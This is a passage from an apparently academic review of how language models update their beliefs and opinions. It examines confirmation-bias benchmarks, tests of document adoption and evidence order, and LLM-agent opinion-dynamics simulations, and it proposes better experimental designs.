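The main evidence for confirmation bias comes from tests of defeasible reasoning, in which a conclusion holds by default until an exception turns up. Sadhu, Shahad and Marino (2026), in *DERELAB*, generated conversations about objects with invented names, so that models could not rely on what they already knew. For example, a model might read that the Kitylu is red and that red objects are generally cubic, and then that the Kitylu is an exception. After each new fact, the model had to answer "yes", "no" or "unknown" when asked whether the information so far supported a hypothesis. A program worked out the correct answer from the rules.

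To measure bias, Sadhu and colleagues took the turns that came after a model had answered "yes". They compared its accuracy when the next fact strengthened the hypothesis with its accuracy when the next fact weakened it. (Other researchers use the term differently. For Kim and Torr (2025), in *Single LLM Debate, MoLaCE*, confirmation bias is a model's tendency to follow a leading question.)

| Model | Accuracy, supporting fact (default rules) | Accuracy, contrary fact (default rules) | Gap (default rules) | Gap (inheritance) |
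|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 97.0% | 3.5% | 0.935 | 0.246 |
| Qwen3-32B | 97.6% | 30.7% | 0.670 | 0.295 |
| GPT-5-mini | 87.1% | 20.3% | 0.668 | 0.003 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 69.7% | 14.9% | 0.548 | 0.364 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 99.4% | 90.7% | 0.088 | 0.249 |
| Qwen3-32B with extended thinking | 88.1% | 87.3% | 0.008 | 0.065 |
| Gemma-4-26B-A4B | 95.4% | 96.1% | −0.007 | 0.307 |

The default-rule tasks use chains of general rules like the one about red objects. In the inheritance tasks, categories pass properties down to their subcategories unless something blocks them. Across ten model configurations and both kinds of task, 17 of 19 testable gaps were statistically significant. A significant gap can still be small, and one of the 17 was less than one percentage point. It came from Qwen3-32B with extended thinking, a mode in which the model writes out its reasoning before it answers.

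A preference for "yes" could produce the same gap. The right answer is usually "yes" after a supporting fact and "no" after a contrary one, so a program that printed "yes" every time would score close to 100% on the first and close to zero on the second, almost exactly as GPT-5.1 did. A program that always repeated its last answer would score about the same. On turns where the previous answer was "no" and the next fact supports the hypothesis, a model with confirmation bias would stick to "no", whereas one with a preference for "yes" would switch readily. Those turns could distinguish the two explanations, but Sadhu and colleagues left them out of the analysis.

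*Large language models exhibit unreliable updating of clinical judgment* (2026) found that when models estimated a patient's risk, strong signs of deterioration moved the estimate about 20 percentage points more than equally strong signs of improvement. The imbalance remained after the researchers accounted for how much room the estimate had to move. This lean toward higher risk could easily be mistaken for confirmation bias if a model started with a high estimate, though it would look like overweighting contrary evidence if the model started with a low one.

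However, a blanket preference for "yes" can't fully explain GPT-5.1's results, because the model handled 71% of contrary facts correctly in the inheritance tasks. The prompt for those tasks was clearer, with instructions to answer "no" if something blocked the property and "unknown" if the model couldn't tell. The prompt for default rules listed the same three answers with no instructions on when to use each.

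That omission matters because a broken chain of rules doesn't show that its conclusion is false. Suppose red objects are generally cubic and cubic objects are generally heavy. If the Kitylu is red but not cubic, it could still be heavy for some other reason. The benchmark treats the hypothesis as defeated, so the correct answer in the benchmark is "no". But "unknown" is also a reasonable answer, and it would be scored as a failure to revise.

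GPT-5-mini's results fit this explanation well. When asked separately, it correctly said that a contrary fact weakened the hypothesis 95.4% of the time, but it gave the expected answer about the hypothesis itself only 20.3% of the time. Sadhu and colleagues conclude that it recognised the contrary evidence and kept answering "yes" anyway. Yet when the correct answer changed between the first and last turn, it wrongly kept its first answer only 2% of the time. It may often have moved from "yes" to "unknown". GPT-5.1 seems more prone to keeping its first answer, which it did in 43% of those cases. The expected reading can't have been too obscure, since Gemma-4-31B found it about nine times in ten.

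Question order doesn't explain the gap. Models normally said whether the facts supported the hypothesis before they said whether the latest fact had strengthened or weakened it. Sadhu and colleagues reversed the two questions for six models. The gap stayed about the same for Gemma-4-31B and grew for the other five. In Gemma-4-26B-A4B it went from roughly zero to 0.259, so the usual order had hidden a gap in that model. They didn't test GPT-5.1 with the questions reversed.

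The difficulty of the logic probably explains much of the lower accuracy on contrary facts. A model that has just answered "yes" can repeat that answer after a supporting fact and be right, but after a contrary fact it has to work out whether the fact breaks the chain or a more reliable source has already overruled it. The prompts demanded a single word and no explanation, so a model without a separate reasoning mode had to do this without writing out any steps. When Qwen3-32B could reason first, its accuracy on contrary facts rose from 30.7% to 87.3%. More reasoning might also remove a bias in weighing evidence, but the simpler explanation is that the model couldn't apply the rules without writing out the steps. However, GPT-5-mini also reasons and still had a large gap on default rules.

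GPT-5.1's behaviour is a problem for a user who reports an exception and gets the old conclusion back, whatever the cause. But the test resembles the visible-answer runs of Kumaran and colleagues more than the hidden-answer ones. Because the names are invented, models learned nothing about them in training, so the "prior belief" is just the answer the model gave one turn earlier, which is still in the conversation. Running the same updates with earlier answers removed would show how much of the gap comes from the model favouring its own earlier answers.

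### Evidence from newer models

The models in the latitude experiment date from 2024 and early 2025. The newest in DERELAB are GPT-5.1 and the Gemma 4 family, and some of its other models are much older. Neither study tested GPT-6, Claude 5 or Gemini 4, so the direct comparisons of agreeing and contrary evidence use models at least a generation behind the strongest ones.

An indirect test is to present the same evidence in different orders. An ideal observer should reach the same conclusion each time. If a model discounts evidence that contradicts its current view, however, the first piece should have an outsized influence, because it sets the view that later pieces have to overcome. Rabin and Schrag's misreading agent behaves this way.

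*Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (2026) tested whether models' final beliefs depend on the order in which they read the same scientific evidence. Moving an item to the front changed the final belief by about 0.26 decibans (a unit of log odds) for GPT-5.6-sol and 0.55 for Claude Opus 5, which change the odds by about 6% and 14%. A simpler classifier shifted by 4.16 decibans, which multiplies the odds by 2.6. The small effects in the two strong models suggest that early evidence does little to bias how they weigh later evidence. The test doesn't rule out a bias towards beliefs the models held before reading the evidence, since that would affect evidence in every position.

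Some recent open models still overreact to new evidence in general. In *Same Answer, Different Future*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) showed nine models a record of coin tosses, added new tosses and measured how far the models' predictions moved. An ideal observer would give 64 old tosses the same weight as 64 new ones. When the models read the old tosses as a sequence, they gave those 64 only as much weight as 20 to 53 new ones, so the new tosses moved their predictions too far. The largest model, with 397 billion parameters, came no closer to 64 than the smallest.

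Li and colleagues estimated a single weight from new tosses that pointed in both directions, so their figures can't be used to tell whether contrary tosses counted for more than agreeing ones. But the error almost vanished when the models first wrote down the number of heads and tails, with the 64 old tosses then counting as 58 to 67 new ones. The models' predictions also followed the written count when it was wrong. Writing out intermediate steps can therefore correct how a model weighs evidence, but those steps become part of the context, so a mistake in them carries over into the answer.

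## How a model's response changes with distance from its own view

If the linear rule describes language models, a document's influence should fall steadily as its claim gets further from the model's prior. A 2024 experiment found a very similar pattern, but later work suggests that numerical distance was partly a proxy for how plausible the claim was to the model. In the study that came closest to tracing a full curve, the agents were also told how people react to opposing posts, which makes the curve hard to interpret.

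### Documents with altered facts

In *ClashEval*, Wu, Wu and Zou (2024) asked six models 1,294 questions about drug doses, Olympic records, news stories, dates, names and places. Each model answered once from memory and once with a document that contained an answer. The researchers changed the document's answer by controlled amounts, multiplying numbers by factors from 0.1 to 10, moving years by up to a century, and swapping names for slight, significant or comical variants. Bob Green, for example, might become Rob Greene, Bilgorn Grevalle or Blob Lawnface.

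| Model | Took a wrong document over a correct prior | Kept the correct prior | Took a correct document over a wrong prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus | 31% | 59% | 90% |
| Claude Sonnet | 40% | 44% | 88% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 49% | 39% | 86% |
| Llama 3 | 53% | 21% | 79% |
| GPT-4o | 61% | 33% | 90% |
| GPT-3.5 | 63% | 24% | 84% |

In the remaining cases the models gave a third answer. When their prior answer was wrong and the document was correct, they kept the prior answer only 4% to 7% of the time, but they commonly accepted wrong answers from documents.

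Models adopted the document's answer less often as the alterations grew. GPT-4o, for example, gave 20 mg as the maximum daily dose of olanzapine for agitation, when the correct answer was 30 mg. It switched to 45 mg when the document gave that figure, but stayed at 20 mg when the document gave 3, 12 or 300 mg. Wu and colleagues fitted straight lines to the adoption rate against the size of the alteration and found clear negative slopes. The lines for the models that did best overall started lower and fell more steeply.

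These adoption rates are close to source weights, because if a model always answers with either its own number or the document's, its average answer moves by the adoption rate times the distance between the two. The linear rule therefore predicts that the adoption rate will fall in a straight line as that distance grows.

Fitting a line shows that adoption fell, but not that a line describes the fall better than a curve or a step. The plots also use distance from the correct answer, which matches distance from the prior only when the model was right. For numerical questions, this distance is logarithmic. If the correct dose is 30 mg, documents giving 3 mg and 300 mg count as equally far away, although one is off by 27 mg and the other by 270 mg. A straight line on that scale is curved in milligrams, and the linear rule doesn't specify which scale to use.

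Adoption also depended on the model's confidence and on the prompt. Each ten-point rise in the probability of a model's first answer lowered adoption by about 1 to 4.5 points, depending on the subject. GPT-4 relied on the document less when prompted to use reasonable judgement than when prompted to adhere to it strictly. So $\beta$ and $\gamma$ would have to change with the model's confidence and the prompt, but the rule doesn't allow for either.

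A falling slope here does not indicate confirmation bias. Nobody told the models how reliable the documents were, so an ideal observer would also discount a dose ten times too high as a likely misprint. GPT-4o erred by discounting wrong documents too little.

### Plausible errors and distant ones

In *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models*, Kawada and Kellis (2026) separated plausibility from numerical distance. They ran over ten million trials on twelve open models from the Llama, Qwen3, Gemma 4 and Ministral 3 families. They first measured the probability a model gave to various answers, then presented one of those answers as a user's suggestion or a tool's output.

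The arithmetic experiment compared each model's most common mistake with other wrong answers about equally far from the truth. Gemma-4-31B adopted its own typical mistake 65% of the time and the matched alternatives 6% of the time. Two Llama models with 70 billion parameters adopted theirs 99% of the time and the alternatives 63% to 66% of the time. All nine models in this experiment adopted their own typical mistake more often than the alternatives. On word problems, models accepted near misses most readily and answers a tenth of the correct value least readily, much as in ClashEval. But distance alone can't explain that pattern, since numbers at the same distance can differ tenfold in their influence.

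A preference for familiar mistakes isn't necessarily a bias, because an ideal observer also ends up more confident in an answer it already favoured. To check whether the models gave their priors the right influence, Kawada and Kellis fitted

$$\log\frac{p(v)}{p(y)}=k\,\log\frac{q(v)}{q(y)}+\phi$$

where $v$ is the suggested answer and $y$ the correct one. The probabilities $q$ come from before the suggestion and $p$ from after it, and $\phi$ is the push from the suggestion itself. An ideal observer has a $k$ of exactly 1. A $k$ above 1 would count the prior twice, which is one form of confirmation bias.

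All nine models had a $k$ between 0.20 and 0.65, so they gave their own priors too little influence, and the relationship was very nearly linear in log odds. On a yes-or-no question, a model with a $k$ of 0.4 that starts at 0.9 treats its prior as if it were 0.71, before it considers the new evidence. This is consistent with the overreaction to contrary advice that Kumaran and colleagues found in older models. In every model, $k$ was lower for a tool's output than for a user's suggestion, so a test of distance has to present every document in the same way.

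Kawada and Kellis also found that models can adopt a suggestion even when they judge it poorly. In logic puzzles, models adopted 93% to 100% of the wrong answers that they had rejected when asked to check them separately. People in the death-penalty experiments likewise gave studies poor ratings but still moved towards their conclusions. Reasoning may help, but few of the models reasoned much. Gemma-4-31B was the exception on the physics and biology problems, adopting 45% of wrong suggestions in the third of cases where it reasoned least and 21% in the third where it reasoned most.

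### Simulated users who know their own stubbornness

The most complete measurements across distances come from a simulated social network in *Polarization Dynamics Under Algorithmic Recommendations in LLM-Based Online Social Networks* (Safarpoor Dehkordi, Nasim and colleagues, 2026). Each agent started with one of 11 opinions on remote work, from −1 ("as strongly against as you can be") to +1, and one of five degrees of stubbornness, both described in words. The agent read one post and then chose its new opinion from the same 11 phrases. The researchers tested every combination of sender's opinion, reader's opinion and stubbornness at least ten times, for a total of at least 6,050 responses per model.

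| | DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4.1-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of any change, least stubborn agents | 0.64 | 0.78 | 0.72 |
| Chance of any change, most stubborn agents | 0.33 | 0.51 | 0.37 |
| Chance of any change at the greatest distance | 0.17 | 0.24 | 0.08 |
| Moved further to own side after an opposing post | 27% | 40% | 31% |
| Became more extreme after a milder post from own side | 18% | 23% | 22% |

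The chance that an agent changed its opinion rose with distance, peaked at a distance of 0.4 to 0.6, and then declined. The opinion scale is 2 units long, so the peak lies between 0.2 and 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1. This appears to contradict the linear rule, which puts the peak in displacement at a distance of half the scale or more.

However, displacement depends on how far and in which direction an agent moves, as well as on its chance of updating. If every agent that changed its opinion covered the same fraction of the gap, GPT-4o-mini's 0.24 chance of updating at a distance of 2 would produce as much movement on average as a 0.96 chance at a distance of 0.5, so its displacement might still be rising at a distance of 2. For GPT-4.1-mini, the equivalent chance at 0.5 is 0.32. That is lower than the average for even its most stubborn agents, so its displacement would have peaked at a shorter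 distance. The assumption that agents cover the same fraction of the gap is doubtful, because many of the changes were moves away from the sender.

Only an agent at one end of the scale can be 2 units away from a sender, and that agent can't become more extreme. If it reacts against the post, the experiment records no change. Some of the decline at long distances may therefore be backfire that the scale can't record.

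Backfire was common where the scale had room for it, although neither the linear rule nor its clipped version allows any. But the prompt had suggested this response. It told agents that a convincing post, "especially one expressing a view close to yours", might persuade them, and that a strongly opposing one could make them dig in. It added that these reactions were optional and that one post usually changes little. The measured curve closely resembles the one described in the prompt, so it may show how well the models follow a description of human behaviour rather than how they weigh evidence. Another study of language models, discussed below with source labels, found no backfire.

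Safarpoor Dehkordi and colleagues gave agents who opposed remote work a polite post in favour of it, and in some runs added a sentence saying that anyone who disagreed wasn't paying attention. With that sentence, the average move towards the sender dropped from 0.23 to 0.06, and the share of agents moving that way dropped from 53% to 27%. The sender's position was the same in both versions, so a rule based only on distance can't explain the difference. But the agents' prompt had named dismissive posts as a cause of pushback, so we don't know whether a model would react this way without the hint.

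The agents also knew their assigned opinion and how stubborn they were supposed to be, so distance here means distance from a role. Chen, Chen and Li (2026) show in *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?* that the role matters. They had eight models judge 3,016 pairs of replies from a Reddit forum where people invite others to change their minds. One reply in each pair had succeeded and the other had failed. The models judged the replies first while playing the original poster and then as outside observers, and all eight were harder to persuade as observers.

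That comparison means that a curve measured on role-players may not carry over to an ordinary assistant. It doesn't show how a model treats evidence against its own beliefs, since an observer is predicting somebody else's reaction. Even in the first-person role, the models were poor substitutes for the posters. GPT-5.5 agreed most closely with the posters, scoring 0.178 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

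In full simulations with 100 agents, opinions ended up at an average distance of 0.80 from neutral, out of a possible 1. Recommending new contacts or showing posts to strangers raised this to 0.90 or more, partly because agents read more posts. The linear rule can't generate this sort of polarization. But a network of only peers doesn't test Mao and colleagues' published model, which gives peers a fixed weight.

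### Agents who accept distant views

Cau, Pansanella and colleagues (2025), in *Language-Driven Opinion Dynamics in Agent-Based Simulations with LLMs*, found no regular decline in agents' responses with distance from their own views. They had 140 agents debate the Ship of Theseus, the puzzle of whether a ship is still the same ship after someone has replaced every part. The agents ran on Llama 3 8B or Mistral 7B, both small models from 2024 or earlier, and held opinions on a seven-point scale. In each exchange, one agent argued its case and the other accepted, rejected or ignored it. Accepting meant moving one point towards the speaker.

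When opinions started out evenly spread, Llama agents accepted nearly everything. Agents who agreed with the statement accepted agreeing views somewhat more readily, but they also accepted some strongly opposed views 100% of the time. Under a bounded-confidence rule, those views should have had no influence. Mistral agents were more selective. They were more likely to accept an argument the more strongly it agreed with the statement, regardless of how far it was from their own opinion. An agent that strongly disagreed would therefore accept a view from the far end of the scale more readily than one close to its own.

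Groups usually came to agree with the statement they were given, whether it said the ship was the same or different. A preference for "yes" explains this better than any fixed view about ships. The published version, *Selective agreement, not sycophancy* (2025), concludes that the agents showed "neither bounded confidence nor indiscriminate agreement". Probine and colleagues' fitted networks are consistent with this conclusion, since they gave negligible extra weight to like-minded messages.

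However, the acceptance rates weren't stable. When 101 of the 140 agents began in strong disagreement and the statement was that the ship was different, Llama agents almost never accepted agreeing views. Each exchange involves only two agents, so the rest of the group shouldn't affect how a pair behaves. The rates may have changed because the arguments were different, or because some combinations of opinions came up only a few times.

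These simulations also can't provide valid source weights, because the simulator moves agents by a fixed step. An agent that accepts everything moves one point whether the speaker is one point away or six. Dividing displacement by distance gives a weight of 1 in the first case and 1/6 in the second, so the agent appears to discount distant views even though it accepts them all.

### When the message changes on the way

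A language model may misread the position a writer intended to express. *Bayesian Belief Layer for Controllable Opinion Dynamics in LLM Agents* measures this error. Its agents, which put numerical beliefs into words, debate whether a fictional town should expand its railway or keep its roads. The same model, in a separate role, reads each comment and estimates how strongly it supports the railway. A formula then updates the listener's belief. Because the researchers chose that formula, the results don't show how a model's own weighting of an opinion changes with distance from its own view.

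The position itself can shift. The estimates followed the speakers' beliefs closely but not exactly, with correlations of 0.94 to 0.97. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, for example, a belief of 0.35 was estimated as 0.24. Small errors of this kind added up among agents who were easy to persuade. Groups that should have settled at 0.50 ended at 0.50 with GPT-5.4, 0.44 with GPT-5.4-mini, 0.15 with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 0.01 with Llama 4 Scout.

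Such distortion can create a slope where none exists. Suppose a listener at 0.8 gives every source a weight of 0.2. If a source at 0.35 comes across as 0.24, the listener perceives a distance of 0.56 and moves by 0.2 × 0.56 = 0.112. An experimenter who thinks the distance is 0.45 will calculate a weight of 0.112 / 0.45 ≈ 0.25. For a source at 0 that comes across correctly, the experimenter will calculate 0.20. The weight then seems to fall with distance, although it was constant. Independent ratings of each document's position would guard against this error.

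### Measuring the slope properly

A better experiment would use several hundred factual claims and their negations, so that a preference for "yes" cancels out. The experimenter would first ask the model for its probability of each claim many times, in separate conversations, and keep those answers out of the later prompts. The probability alone isn't enough, because new evidence can move equal estimates by different amounts. Li and colleagues matched cases in which a model gave the same estimate, within 0.02, after reading either a full record of coin tosses or a summary of it. New tosses then moved Gemma-3-27B's estimate further after the summary (0.238 against 0.153), but moved Qwen3.8-27B's further after the full record (0.110 against 0.044). Some of the claims should therefore be about invented topics, where the experimenter controls how much evidence the prior rests on.

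Next, the model would read a short report, from a checker with a stated accuracy, that affirms or denies the claim. The wording, length, tone and label would stay the same throughout. The prompt would assign no role or opinion and give no hints about persuasion. Control runs would contain an irrelevant report.

When a source simply calls a claim true or false, its position is always 1 or 0, so its distance from the model's view depends entirely on the model's confidence. Separating the effects of distance and confidence requires some reports with intermediate positions. A forecaster could give a claim a 30% chance, and the prompt could state that 30% of the claims it rates at 30% turn out to be true. If half of all the claims the forecaster judges are true, this report should multiply the model's odds that the claim is true by 3/7, whatever the model believed before.

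The experimenter could then compare several curves. In the table below, the source is at 0 and each curve moves an agent at 0.5 by 0.10. The other columns show how far each curve moves agents that start nearer to the source or further from it.

| Curve | Weight at distance $d$ | $d=0.1$ | $d=0.25$ | $d=0.5$ | $d=0.75$ | $d=0.9$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | $0.2$ | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.18 |
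| Linear | $0.3-0.2d$ | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.10 | 0.11 | 0.11 |
| Clipped linear | $\max(0,\,0.6-0.8d)$ | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Threshold | $0.2$ up to $d=0.6$, then $0$ | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Ideal observer, source right 60% of the time | $(1-d)/(3-d)$ | 0.03 | 0.07 | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.04 |
| Same source, prior discounted ($k=0.4$) | – | −0.12 | −0.05 | 0.10 | 0.24 | 0.28 |

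The last row applies Kawada and Kellis's formula. This agent moves away from a source that nearly agrees with it, because it loses more confidence by discounting its prior than it gains from the agreement. The suggestions in their experiments were much stronger than this source's, so the reversal would not have appeared there.

At a distance of 0.25, the constant, linear and ideal curves are within 0.02 of one another, and ordinary variation between runs could easily hide differences that small. The curves are far apart at 0.9, so most runs should use claims that the model is very sure about.

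The source's accuracy also affects how easily bias can be told apart from sound reasoning. When the source is right 60% of the time, the ideal observer's weight stays within 0.03 of the straight line $0.36(1-d)$. That line has $\beta=\gamma$, the steepest slope relative to $\beta$ that the linear rule allows, so perfectly sound reasoning would look like the strongest possible bias. The two are easier to distinguish when the source is more accurate. At 95% accuracy, the ideal weight barely falls at first, from 0.94 at a distance of 0.1 to 0.90 at 0.5, and then drops to 0.64 at 0.9. Kumaran and colleagues compared Gemma 3 12B with the ideal curve at 80% accuracy, but they didn't test the other candidates.

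None of the first five curves allows backfire. *Human-Agent Interaction in Synthetic Social Networks* (2025) describes one that does, a cubic curve based on social judgement theory. Agents move towards messages within a certain distance and away from those beyond it. The researchers programmed this rule into their agents rather than observing it in a model, but the curve would be a useful addition to the comparison.

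Researchers should compare the curves on claims they did not use for fitting. A constant weight is the linear rule with $\gamma=0$, so the linear rule can never do worse on the data used for fitting, but it can do worse on new claims. The hardest test would be to fit the curves at short and medium distances and then predict responses at the longest distances. The predictions should cover both individual answers and averages, because an average weight of 0.2 could mean that the model moves a fifth of the way to the source's position every time, or that it adopts that position one time in five and ignores it otherwise.

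An experimenter with this many options could probably find a version of the experiment that favours almost any curve. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (2026) illustrates the danger with anchoring, the pull of an initial number on later estimates. Nine models, three kinds of system prompt, three anchor distances, three ways of presenting the anchor, five questions and two rules for outliers already give 2,430 versions of one experiment. When testing how a model's response changes with distance from its own view, the most important choice to fix in advance is whether to measure opinions as probabilities or in log odds.

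## What the model is anchored to

Under the linear rule, an agent keeps returning to its innate opinion, which Mao and Akyol set equal to the first opinion they observe. In a language model, at least four things could serve as the innate opinion: a trained-in view (a position the model returns to regardless of the opinion an experimenter assigns it), the persona in its prompt, an earlier answer in its context, or the user's opinion. In most group experiments so far, the trained-in view appears to have the strongest influence, while the assigned opinion has a weak one. But those experiments mostly used small models, and some of what looks like a trained-in view may be a tendency to agree.

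An experimenter can tell the four anchors apart only by changing them one at a time. Further training should move the first, and a new persona should move the second. In an ordinary chat, the trained-in view and the earlier answer usually match, so a model that returns to its earlier answer could be responding to either.

### One opinion that pulls every agent

Probine and colleagues simulated discussions of climate change, vaccines and gun control among 30 agents, all running on the same small model (Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3 8B or Gemma 3 4B). Before each post, an agent read up to ten posts by its neighbours in a network and wrote a private justification. The researchers scored the posts on a scale from −1 to 1 and fitted eight equations to the scores. The fullest of them is

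$$z_i(t+1)=\lambda_{\text{self}}\,z_i(t)+\lambda_{\text{neigh}}\sum_j H_{ij}\,z_j(t)+\lambda_0\,z_i(0)+\lambda_b\,b$$

Here $z_i(t)$ is agent $i$'s opinion, and the four $\lambda$ weights add up to one. $H_{ij}$ divides the neighbours' weight among them and can favour like-minded ones. The new element is $b$, a single opinion that pulls every agent equally. The researchers estimate $b$ from the data.

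The other seven equations leave out some of these terms. Two are plain averaging and the Friedkin–Johnsen model, and two more are the same models with a preference for like-minded neighbours added. The fifth adds $b$ to the Friedkin–Johnsen model, without that preference. The last two leave out neighbours and keep $b$, one with the starting opinion and one without it.

For each model and topic, Probine and colleagues fitted the equations to 24 discussions and predicted eight others. The table shows how much adding $b$ to the Friedkin–Johnsen model reduced the error in the predicted average opinion. The other columns come from the fullest equation.

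| Model and topic | Cut in error | Weight on starting opinion | Weight on neighbours | Weight on $b$ | Position of $b$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, climate | 81% | 0.020 | 0.02 | 0.31 | 0.68 |
| Llama, gun control | 82% | 0.038 | 0.00 | 0.29 | 0.85 |
| Llama, vaccines | 88% | 0.035 | 0.04 | 0.26 | 0.60 |
| Qwen, climate | 56% | 0.004 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.54 |
| Qwen, gun control | 66% | 0.000 | 0.05 | 0.27 | 0.64 |
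| Qwen, vaccines | 60% | 0.002 | 0.17 | 0.22 | 0.49 |
| Gemma, climate | 14% | 0.005 | 0.08 | 0.31 | 0.35 |
| Gemma, gun control | 25% | 0.002 | 0.16 | 0.17 | 0.40 |
| Gemma, vaccines | 85% | 0.015 | 0.02 | 0.37 | 0.57 |

The weight on an agent's starting opinion never exceeds 0.04 per time step, but this understates its influence, because the 60% to 70% weight on the agent's current opinion cancels out once opinions settle. In a settled group, the starting opinion's share is $\lambda_0/(\lambda_0+\lambda_b)$, which is at most 12%. According to the fitted equation, a group of Llama agents that all started at −1 on gun control would settle at 0.63.

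The linear rule anchors each agent to its own starting value, but that is not the anchor in these discussions. A shared pull, $b$, predicts where the average opinion goes but misses ways in which the agents continue to disagree. Adding $b$ made predictions of how much the agents' opinions varied worse in all nine cases, by 6% to 21%.

Leaving out the neighbours changed the error in the average by less than 5%, so it is very hard to tell whether agents prefer like-minded neighbours. Probine and colleagues say that weighting by similarity changes error by a few percent at most, but their detailed results show reductions of up to 15% in equations without $b$ and changes of 2% or less in equations with it. For Llama on vaccines, the estimated preference reached the upper limit of their search, where a neighbour who is 0.1 further away gets less than a thousandth of the weight. This preference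 barely improved the fit because the neighbours' total weight is only 0.04.

Probine and colleagues therefore call the preference weakly identified. The linear rule doesn't discount peers, so a flat result would not count against it.

The measurements raise a bigger doubt about the tiny weight on each agent's assigned stance. That weight is surprising because the prompt repeated the stance before every post and called it the agent's "stable perspective". The researchers scored the starting opinion from a sentence in the prompt but later opinions from posts. If the scoring program scored "completely opposed" as −0.8 and a well-argued opposing post as −0.2, the agent would seem to have moved by 0.6 without changing its mind, and the fit could attribute that movement to $b$.

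The program's scores correlated only moderately with human ratings of 100 Llama posts on climate change. It recognised strong agreement well but was less reliable on sceptical posts. Some agents clearly stayed in character, including a Gemma agent that posted a fierce attack on vaccine safety. Probine and colleagues warn that $b$ may combine trained-in views with effects of the prompt, habits of language and quirks of the scoring.

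### Trained-in views and the habit of agreeing

All nine values of $b$ are positive, so the agents were drawn towards agreeing with the statement under discussion. A model with no view could show the same pull if it tends to agree, as Cau and colleagues' agents did about the Ship of Theseus.

Berjawi, Fenza and Khatoun (2026), in *Bias Amplification in Multi-Agent Network*, had 50 Llama 3.2 agents discuss four policies for ten rounds, starting from moderate opinions on a scale from −2 to 2. Average support rose by 0.78 for stricter immigration policy, 0.77 for aggressive action on climate change and 0.66 for vaccine mandates. This drift is hard to explain as a political view, because few political outlooks combine stricter immigration policy with aggressive climate action. A uniform habit of agreeing can't be the whole explanation either, because support for AI safety regulation rose by only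 0.02.

A better test presents each statement along with its negation. An agent with a view on whether the earth is flat should accept only one of the two, while an agent biased toward agreement will tend to accept both. *Disentangling Interaction and Bias Effects in Opinion Dynamics of Large Language Models* (Brockers, Ehrlich and Priesemann, 2025) uses this method with pairs of agents on 12 topics, from vaccination to whether pizza is better than sushi. The six models tested include GPT-4o mini and Grok 4.1 Fast. The agents gave their opinions outside the conversation so that their answers could not influence later rounds.

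They then estimated four influences on each change of opinion: the partner's view, the trained-in view, a tendency to agree, and the first speaker's opening position. In most models, the trained-in view had the most influence, followed by the partner's view. The estimated trained-in views also largely matched the answers the models gave when asked alone. A tendency to agree appeared in some cases, notably in a version of Mixtral that its developers had retrained to remove alignment. Grok was also an exception, because its pairs ended up about as far apart as they had started.

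Brockers and colleagues also changed the training directly, by sorting climate messages from Telegram into five levels of opinion and training a separate copy of Mixtral on each. The opinion the agents converged on shifted to match the messages. This is better evidence that training can set the anchor than any fitted equation, although it comes from one model and one topic.

### Discussions that plain averaging can explain

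Plain averaging has no anchor, yet it fits some discussions well. In *Opinion dynamics and mutual influence with LLM agents through dialog simulation*, five agents discussed the question "What kind of person is Noah?", and DeepSeek V3 followed the DeGroot averaging formula almost perfectly. The researchers chose a fictional person to limit the influence of what models had learned in training. In each round, they prompted agents to "combine others' messages with your previous opinions", which is close to an instruction to average.

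The good fit is therefore compatible with a strong trained-in pull on topics such as vaccines. It is also less impressive than it sounds, because the DeGroot equation has 20 free weights for five agents and the researchers tested it on the same discussion they had used to fit those weights. They also didn't adjust the errors for how much opinions moved, so almost any averaging rule will fit a group that agrees early and then stays put.

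The fitted influence weights look unstable. When five different models talked to one another, the fitted DeGroot equation attributed 76% of the influence on DeepSeek V3 to Qwen 2.5. In a second discussion, which differed mainly in reminding agents of their first message, the Friedkin–Johnsen equation attributed none of it to Qwen. Both equations fit the opinions closely, so a close fit doesn't establish which agent persuaded which.

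Averaging also explains a result that Berjawi and colleagues attribute to language-based reasoning. They fixed the opinions of ten of their 50 agents at 2, the top of the scale, and measured how far the others moved. A Friedkin–Johnsen model predicted a shift of 0.47, but the Llama agents moved by 1.49 to 1.92, depending on the topic. For the Friedkin–Johnsen model, the researchers assumed that each agent keeps half its weight on its starting opinion, and they did not fit this value to the data. If each agent instead adopted the average opinion of the other 49, the shift after ten rounds would be about 1.80, so the Llama agents behaved much like averagers that give no weight to their starting opinions.

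Their results also show that other agents can have far more influence than they did in Probine and colleagues' networks. On AI regulation, opinions hardly drifted without the fixed agents, but ten of them moved the other agents' opinions by 1.49.

### Beliefs that leave the starting range

An average cannot be higher than the highest number in it. If three agents initially assign probabilities of 0.5, 0.55 and 0.6 to a diagnosis, neither plain averaging nor the Friedkin–Johnsen model can raise any agent's probability above 0.6.

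In *Hidden Anchors in Multi-Agent LLM Deliberation*, Pokharel and Dantu (2026) found that language models often move outside the range of their starting probabilities. Three copies of a model diagnosed a patient from a list of symptoms, giving probabilities for their top five diseases. In each of five more rounds, every copy saw its own previous answer and one neighbour's. In one case, Llama 3.1 70B's probability for COVID, the correct answer, rose from 0.60 to 0.93, although no copy had started that high.

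Their explanation is that each agent has a hidden anchor $b_i$, which need not equal its first answer:

$$x_i(k+1)=x_i(k)+\alpha\,\bigl(x_j(k)-x_i(k)\bigr)+\beta_i\,\bigl(b_i-x_i(k)\bigr)$$

The first adjustment moves agent $i$ towards its neighbour $j$, and the second moves it towards its anchor. When $\beta_i=0$, the model is plain averaging, and when $b_i$ is the agent's first answer, it is essentially the Friedkin–Johnsen model. More free parameters always improve the fit to known data, so the researchers estimated the anchors from two runs of each case and used them to predict the changes in a third.

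| Model | Runs that left the starting range by more than 0.10 | Variation explained in new runs, averaging | Variation explained in new runs, hidden anchor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 77% | 5% | 44% |
| Qwen3 32B | 23% | 10% | 8% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 27% | 13% | below zero |

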